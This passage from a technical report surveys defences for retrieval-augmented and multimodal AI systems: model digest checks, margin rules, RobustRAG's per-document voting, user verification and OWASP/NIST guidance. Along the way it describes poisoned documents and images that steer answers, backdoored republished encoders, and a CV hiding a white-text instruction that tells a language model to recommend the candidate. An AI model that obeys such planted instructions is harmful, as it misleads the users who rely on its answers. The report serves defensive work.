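The operator also needs to record where an encoder came from, because an attacker may republish a well-known model with a backdoor. The operator can calculate the model file's digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the original publisher's digest. In Eric's experiment, the program checked the embedding model's name and full digest before using its vectors. The same check works for connectors and other downloaded components.

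Checking a file's digest takes very little effort, but a match proves only that the file is the one the publisher released. The check can't detect a backdoor that came from the publisher or from poisoned training data.

### Withholding an answer when the result is close

An application can refuse to answer unless the best match leads the second best by a minimum margin m:

answer only if s₁ − s₂ > m

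This rule would catch attacks that stop as soon as the target ranks first, as the query-based illusions did. It would do little against an attacker who has the encoder's parameters and can match the false label far more closely. None of the illusion experiments tested the rule, but judging by the alignment scores, it would probably withhold more correct answers than false ones.

A margin is more useful if it counts the separate sources that support an answer, because an attacker can't raise that count by altering one file more thoroughly.

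### Answering from each document separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in a defence called RobustRAG. An ordinary RAG system gives all the retrieved documents to the language model at once, so one malicious document can change the whole answer. RobustRAG divides the documents into groups, usually of one document each, has the model answer from each group separately, and then combines the answers.

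For multiple-choice questions, it takes a vote. Suppose the search returns ten documents and the attacker can plant one of them. The planted document pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one, leaving nine. If six of those support answer A and three support B, the attacker can only make the vote six to four, so A still wins. In general, the result is safe against k′ planted documents if the winner's lead among the remaining genuine documents is greater than k′.

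Free-form answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" mean the same thing. RobustRAG has two ways of combining them:

- **Keywords.** The system counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards the rare ones. The language model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without the documents. When all ten documents produce an answer, the default settings require a keyword to appear in at least two, so a single planted document can't introduce a new one.
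- **Word by word.** For each next word or part of a word, the system adds up the probabilities that the model assigns with each document. No probability can exceed 1, which limits the influence of one document. If the leading choice isn't far enough ahead, the system can use what the model would have written without any documents.

For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that the answer will stay correct whatever the attacker writes in the planted document, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. With one planted document among ten, they could prove this for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. The tests used 100 questions from each dataset and small language models that are now old.

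RobustRAG did better than its guaranteed minimum against the two attacks the team ran. Those attacks produced the attacker's answer in 37% to 100% of cases without the defence, depending on the test, and in at most 15% with it.

RobustRAG usually had little effect on the accuracy of short answers when there was no attack, although one version lowered it from 69% to 62%. Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. Putting more passages in each group can improve accuracy, but it leaves fewer separate answers to outvote a bad one.

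RobustRAG needs more useful documents than malicious ones. With five planted documents among ten, its guarantee covered no questions. Pathak and Sharma's attack filled all ten places, so RobustRAG would combine ten versions of the same false claim. A later method, *PRA-RAG* (2026), samples groups of three texts and combines their representations. In its default test, only one of the eight retrieved texts was poisoned (20%, rounded down).

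### Whether RobustRAG works with images

The voting rule doesn't require the documents to be text. A model that accepts images could answer from each retrieved image separately, and one planted image would still control only one vote. But Xiang and colleagues tested only text, so their results don't apply to images.

Image collections may often have too few images that show the right answer. To be guaranteed to win against one planted image, that answer needs a lead of at least two votes, which requires at least two genuine images that show it. A question about the colour of a singer's dress at a particular event may have only one. Ju and colleagues also planted three images per question in a system that returned three results, which could leave no genuine images among them.

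Giving the model more images offers only weak protection. In 180 cases where a poisoned image ranked first, *Vis-Poison* found that using three retrieved images instead of one reduced the attack's success rate only from 70.6% to 63.1%. The model received the three images together, so the poisoned one could still affect how the model used the others.

RobustRAG also assumes that the attacker can't alter the question. If the user submits a photograph that someone else has altered, the system includes it with every group, so the photograph could make all the separate answers wrong, and counting votes wouldn't help.

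### Letting people check the result

A search or question-answering service can show the retrieved images beside its answer. A sighted user might then notice an irrelevant image, but not a realistic fake. Blind users need a different check, such as a second description or help from a sighted person. Chen and colleagues note that both take time and that a sighted person isn't always available.

The prototype can show how many descriptions support a claim and which model produced each one, so users can tell whether the claim comes from several models or from one model's repeated outputs.

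### Guidance from OWASP and NIST

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends four groups of measures:

- access controls that keep different users' data apart in the vector database;
- data only from trusted and verified sources, with regular checks for poisoning;
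- a review whenever the operator combines data from different sources, with labels that control access;
- detailed retrieval logs that nobody can change afterwards.

These measures would help against planted images as well as planted text, but the entry doesn't discuss attacks across modalities. Its poisoning example is a CV with a hidden instruction, in white text, for a language model to recommend the candidate. The entry suggests using software that detects hidden text, but this would not detect an image altered to match a sentence.

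According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the new edition of the list, released on 3 August (OWASP, 2026), ranks vector and embedding weaknesses ninth. Eric reports that the entry treats the vector layer as a trust boundary, a point where the application must check what it receives. The entry recommends applying access limits within the search, with verification on the server, because filtering the results afterwards is too late. He lists poisoned search results and attacks that disrupt retrieval among the entry's risks, but none specific to cross-modal attacks.

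*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a broader reference published by the US standards agency NIST, sets out a taxonomy and common terms for attacks and mitigations. OWASP says its 2026 edition expands the links between the risks it lists and frameworks from NIST and others.

Operators of multi-modal services can record the modality of every query and stored item so that Habler and colleagues' scanner can look for cross-modal hubs, a check missing from OWASP's 2025 list. In a service where people normally use text to find images, every result crosses modalities, so the operator would have to compare each image with other images.
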